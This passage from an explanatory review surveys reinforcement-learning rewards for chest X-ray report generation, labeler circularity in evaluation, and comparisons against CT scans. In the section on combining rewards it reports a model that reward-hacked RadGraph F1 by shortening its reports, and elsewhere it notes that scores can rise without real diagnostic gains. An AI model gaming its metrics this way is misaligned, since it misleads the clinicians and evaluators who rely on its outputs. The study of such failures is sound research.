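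A clinician then reviewed a sample of the sentences on which the two programs disagreed, without knowing which program had produced each label. The clinician preferred CheXpert++ in 60% of cases and the original in 27%, and judged both wrong in 12%. A copy can improve on the original because a network that learns the general pattern of negation won't necessarily reproduce every gap in the rules. Smit and colleagues likewise found that a network they trained only on the labeler's output handled the "bony fracture" sentence correctly.

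CheXpert++ repeats nearly all of the original labeler's mistakes because their labels rarely differ. McDermott and colleagues had two clinicians label 540 sentences, chosen to cover every outcome in every category, which makes them harder than a random sample. The original labeler matched the first clinician 69.8% of the time and the second 71.6%, while the clinicians matched each other 78.2% of the time. CheXpert++ matched the second clinician 72.0% of the time. That clinician then spent about three hours labeling 1,086 sentences on which CheXpert++ was least certain, and training it further on those labels raised the match to 79.1%. The improvement was much smaller when the team used the first clinician's labels.

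CheXpert++ is also differentiable, so McDermott and colleagues suggest that it could replace reinforcement learning in systems like the 2019 one. They say reinforcement learning was computationally demanding there and probably made the results less stable. They did not train a report generator with CheXpert++. It labels single sentences, so using it for CCR would require a way to combine those labels into one set per report.

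In *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*, Lovelace and Mortazavi (2020) built a copy of the labeler and trained a generator through it. The copy reproduced the original's labels with an F1 of 98.1 out of 100. A version that could detect only short phrases reached 93.6, probably because "no" is often far from the disease it negates.

A labeler with a gradient doesn't remove the jump involved in choosing a word. Lovelace and Mortazavi dealt with that by giving their labeler a blend of words at each position, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The share of word *i* in the blend is

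yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + β gᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ (the same expression summed over all words)

where πᵢ is the word's probability, gᵢ is random noise, β is the strength of the noise, and τ controls how close the blend is to a single word. If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "mild" 0.4, then without noise the blend is 69% "no" at τ = 0.5 and 98% "no" at τ = 0.1. The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the labels back to the generator.

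They first trained the generator on next-word prediction alone, then added a penalty for disagreement between the labels of the generated and reference reports. The second stage produced a small but statistically reliable gain in F1 for positive findings, pooled over all categories, from 39.8 to 41.1. Precision rose from 46.1 to 47.5 and recall from 35.0 to 36.1, while the fluency metrics barely changed. The earlier switch from older recurrent networks to a transformer, the design behind today's language models, had raised F1 more, from 34.7 to 39.8.

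Recall rose with Lovelace and Mortazavi's method but fell with CCR, and several differences could explain this. They treated "uncertain" as a separate outcome, so hedging where the radiologist hedged reduced the penalty. They also kept next-word prediction in the objective throughout, which rewarded the generator for reproducing the radiologist's positive findings. They did not train the same generator with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much the gradient contributed.

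## What the reward gained and what it cost

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their system that differ only in the reinforcement learning reward: CIDEr alone, CCR alone, or both. The table compares these versions on MIMIC-CXR with TieNet, with copying the report of the most similar training X-ray, and with declaring every patient free of disease. Precision and recall are pooled across all 14 categories, so common findings count for more. F1 is calculated from these pooled values.

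| System | CIDEr | Clinical accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease for anyone | – | 0.828 | – | – | – |
| Copied report | 0.755 | 0.818 | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.39 |
| TieNet | 1.004 | 0.848 | 0.473 | 0.355 | 0.41 |
| CIDEr only | 1.153 | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.39 |
| CCR only | 0.956 | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.33 |
| CIDEr and CCR | 1.046 | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.34 |

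Training on CIDEr alone produced the most fluent reports by that metric, but they were barely more accurate than labeling every patient healthy. Training on CCR alone raised accuracy to 0.868 but lowered the CIDEr score. The version trained on both rewards kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy, recovered about half of the lost CIDEr score, and scored higher than TieNet on both measures.

CCR's advantage over calling everyone healthy may be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues' label counts add up to 137,480 positive labels for 69,031 test cases. With 14 categories per case, a report with no positive labels would be correct for about 86% of labels. Their baseline's accuracy may be lower because it labels every patient "No Finding", which is wrong for most of them. CCR is only about one percentage point more accurate than a report with no positive labels, and TieNet and the CIDEr-only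 version are both less accurate than such a report.

On Open-I, the gain in accuracy nearly disappears. The version with both rewards scored 0.918, compared with 0.916 for CIDEr alone, 0.914 for Noise-RNN, which doesn't use the X-ray, and 0.911 for declaring everyone healthy. Using CCR alone cut the CIDEr score by more than half, from 1.490 to 0.707, and added only 0.001 to accuracy. So few Open-I patients have any given disease that looking for it can improve accuracy only slightly. *RadMatch* tested ten newer models on 590 Open-I cases, and none did significantly better than a fixed template describing a normal chest, which averaged only 0.38 errors per report.

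### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Suppose radiologists assert 1,000 findings in a set of MIMIC-CXR reports. At the precision and recall in the table, the CIDEr-only version reports 360 of them and adds about 500 false ones. The CCR-only version reports 227 and adds about 130, so it removes roughly 370 false findings but misses 133 more real ones. Total errors fall, so accuracy rises, but its reports omit more than three-quarters of the radiologists' findings.

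The clinical reward lowered F1 from about 0.39 to 0.33. Liu and colleagues did not report F1, but Lovelace and Mortazavi noticed the drop, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall. By this measure, TieNet is the best system in the table, and copying the nearest report does slightly better than any of the three versions of Liu and colleagues' model.

The version with both rewards has a precision of zero on five labels: edema (fluid in the lung tissue), fracture, consolidation, lung lesion, and a category for other abnormalities of the lung's lining. Liu and colleagues entered a zero when a system never asserted a finding, so these zeros probably reflect missing assertions more than false ones. The five labels account for 15,327 positive cases in the test data.

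CCR did not cause all of these zeros. Every system that writes its own text scored zero on fracture, and the copying method scored only 0.059. The CIDEr-only version also scored zero on cardiomegaly, the third most common label, and adding CCR raised that to 0.704. But the CIDEr-only version sometimes reported edema correctly, with a precision of 0.266, while the version with both rewards never did.

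Liu and colleagues attribute the poor recall to CCR, under which asserting a finding raises the expected reward only when the finding is more likely than not. They also note that text generators tend to favor common words and neglect rare combinations, which would explain why copying a real report gave the highest recall.

They propose two other objectives, though they did not train with either. One is recall at fixed precision, which means finding as much disease as possible while keeping precision at a chosen level. The other is F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable balance:

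F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the opposite. With β = 2, the CIDEr-only version scores 0.37 and the CCR-only version scores 0.26. With β = 0.5, the CCR-only version scores higher, at 0.47 to 0.41. The higher β suits screening, where the priority is to miss nothing, and the lower one suits intensive care, where doctors need to trust a positive finding.

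Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user make this choice after training. Their clinical reward is

λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

Ghassemi and colleagues picked a random λ between 0 and 1 for each training example and gave it to the network as an input. Raising λ increased precision and lowered recall, with the best F1 at 0.3. A hospital could therefore set λ low for screening and high for confirmation without retraining the model.

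Their results also show that a clinical reward doesn't necessarily improve recall, even when recall is part of the formula. Adding the reward to their basic system raised precision from 0.392 to 0.590 but left recall almost unchanged, moving it from 0.335 to 0.330. Recall reached 0.656, with precision at 0.505, only when they also compared each report's score with the average score of five candidate reports for the same X-ray. This comparison accounts for how hard each X-ray is, which CCR's running average did not.

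### A clinician reads the reports

One of Liu's co-authors, a former clinician, read a sample of the generated reports. The version with both rewards tended to get pleural effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly right, while TieNet missed some of these. This matches the precision scores, so the gain on the common findings is probably real.

Both systems made serious errors elsewhere. They described tubes and lines badly. TieNet tended to mention nasal feeding tubes, and Liu's system tended to mention breathing tubes. Both had difficulty with chest tubes and with PICC lines, which run from the arm to a large vein near the heart. Neither correctly described abnormalities in the lung tissue. The clinician could not conclude from the small sample that either system was better, and neither system could describe most of the findings in an X-ray well, especially when the patient was ill.

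One of the paper's examples shows how a report can be right about the main disease and still be unreliable. The radiologist describes fluid around both lungs, partial collapse, air in the soft tissues and a PICC line. The system reports the fluid and the collapse but not the air or the line. It also writes that there is "no relevant change" from the previous X-ray, although it works from a single image. CCR has no category for such a claim, so it can't reward or penalize it.

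### One labeler for the reward and the test

Under the heading "Be Careful What You Wish For", Liu and colleagues warn that their own scores may mislead. Researchers had often used readability as a proxy for clinical value. CCR should reduce that problem, but they write that they still cannot clearly judge whether their system is better "despite its performance on paper". This especially troubles them because reinforcement learning, in both earlier work and their own, optimizes the scores directly, and nobody knows how well the improvement carries over to the clinic, so they call for better metrics.

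The clinical results are also weaker because the CheXpert labeler supplied both the training reward and the test labels. If the system learned phrases that the labeler classifies easily, its measured accuracy would rise even if its diagnoses stayed the same. Any mistake the labeler makes consistently would count as correct in both training and testing. The clinician's review was the only part of the evaluation that did not use the labeler, and it did not identify a best system.

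This circularity is still common. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the CheXbert labeler both to train their system, DEER, and to test it. For training, they use it to choose the examples on which the model's diagnoses vary most, to compute the F1 reward, and to find the words that matter most to the diagnosis so that those words get more weight.

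The method works well by that test. Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 0.385 to 0.516 and recall from 0.386 to 0.614. CCR had lowered recall, but one would expect this reward to raise it, because the reward gives no credit for agreeing that a disease is absent.

DEER did less well on GREEN, the metric that uses a language model to look for errors, which was not used in training. It scored 0.258, slightly below the 0.264 of PromptMRG, an older system without reinforcement learning, even though DEER had the higher F1, 0.516 against 0.476. A version that Lu and colleagues trained on all the data, instead of a selected 20%, had the same F1 as DEER but a GREEN score of 0.311. Systems that score the same on disease labels can therefore differ in what else their reports get right.

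### Combining accuracy and wording

Lu and colleagues also faced the problem that Liu's team had tried to solve by adding CIDEr to CCR. They compared three ways of training DEER:

| Reward | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

They conclude that mixing the rewards from the start forces the model to give up accuracy for style, and that it should learn to diagnose before it learns to write. The differences in F1 are at most 0.006, too small to show much about the order. The effect on wording is much clearer, since BLEU-4 more than doubled when they added the second reward later, and F1 did not fall.

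Training on a single clinical metric can also go badly wrong. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained their chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with four different rewards from the same starting point. One was RadCliQ, the composite score that Yu and colleagues had fitted to radiologists' error counts. It combines word overlap, similarity of meaning, disease labels and RadGraph F1. Another was GLEU, which measures word overlap much as BLEU does. All figures below except length are scores out of 100.

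| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made every score worse except RadGraph F1. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and Guo and colleagues later found the same weakness in the metric. The other rewards produced higher RadGraph scores than training on RadGraph did, perhaps partly because the reward was a stricter version of the metric than the one in the table.

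Training with RadCliQ as the reward improved every metric, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward. This supports the idea behind CIDEr plus CCR, that several imperfect measures are harder to exploit together than one alone. But training with BERTScore or GLEU also improved every metric, and neither checks diseases explicitly. When a model already has a good deal of radiology knowledge, training it to match the radiologist's text closely seems to make it report many of the right findings too. Gundersen and colleagues caution that longer reports tend to get higher GREEN scores, so GREEN may overstate the gains from BERTScore and GLEU.

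In a third experiment, a factual reward on its own did worse than no reward. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to mark regions of the chest and describe each one before writing its report. When they rewarded only the descriptions, the model attached correct findings to the wrong regions. Its RadGraph F1 was 20.3, compared with 21.2 with neither reward. When they rewarded only the location, the model marked the regions well but repeated the same finding for different regions. They got the best result, 23.7, by rewarding a description only if the model had located the region.

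### Checking the reports against CT

All of these metrics compare the generated report with one that a radiologist happened to write. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in other styles. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of 480 sampled rewrites preserved the clinical interpretation. But when the team shortened the passages on normal findings in the MIMIC-CXR references, the model ranked first by RadCliQ fell to second, and the third-ranked model moved to first. A model's rank can therefore depend on whether its style matches that of the hospital that supplied the references.

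A CT scan can be used to check an X-ray report without depending on anyone's wording. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, studied 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five models wrote reports from the X-rays alone. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the original radiologist's report for each patient, without knowing who or what had written them.

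Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full comparison with CT in the first version of the study, a preprint from December 2025. The table shows their results for lung opacity, the most common finding, which was present on CT in 257 patients. Recall is the share of those patients whose report mentions an opacity. Precision, calculated from the published counts, is the share of reports mentioning an opacity for which CT confirmed one. A serious miss is one the raters considered both unacceptable and clinically significant.

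| Source of report | Serious misses | Clear language | Opacity recall | Opacity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 78.1% | 60.7% | 83% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 75% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 63% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 78% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 88.4% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 88.0% | 16.3% | 64% |

AIRead, a commercial model, had fewer serious misses than the radiologists, and the raters found 84.5% of its reports acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 74.3% of the radiologists' reports. The other four models did worse than the radiologists on both measures. Lingshu and MedVersa wrote the clearest reports but often missed disease, and Lingshu missed all nine cases of pneumothorax. MedGemma found much more disease, but its reports were less clear. The four weaker models included information that a single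 X-ray cannot provide, such as comparisons with earlier images, in 5.4% to 17.4% of ratings, compared with 0.3% for AIRead.

Two of the study's senior authors hold shares in Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and one of them is its chief technical officer. Lim, who has no ties to the company, handled the data and the analysis. The radiologists may also have performed below their usual standard, because a national doctors' strike increased their workload for part of the period. Their reports had a median length of five words, so some of their apparent misses may be findings they saw but chose not to mention.

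The CT comparison, unlike the blinded ratings, still needs a labeler to extract findings from each report. It also includes findings that an X-ray cannot always show. For example, neither the models nor the radiologists reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs).

The radiologists' reports mentioned only about three-fifths of the lung opacities that CT showed. CCR treats such reports as correct, so when a radiologist overlooks an opacity, the system earns 0 for that category if it reports the opacity and 1 if it also leaves it out.
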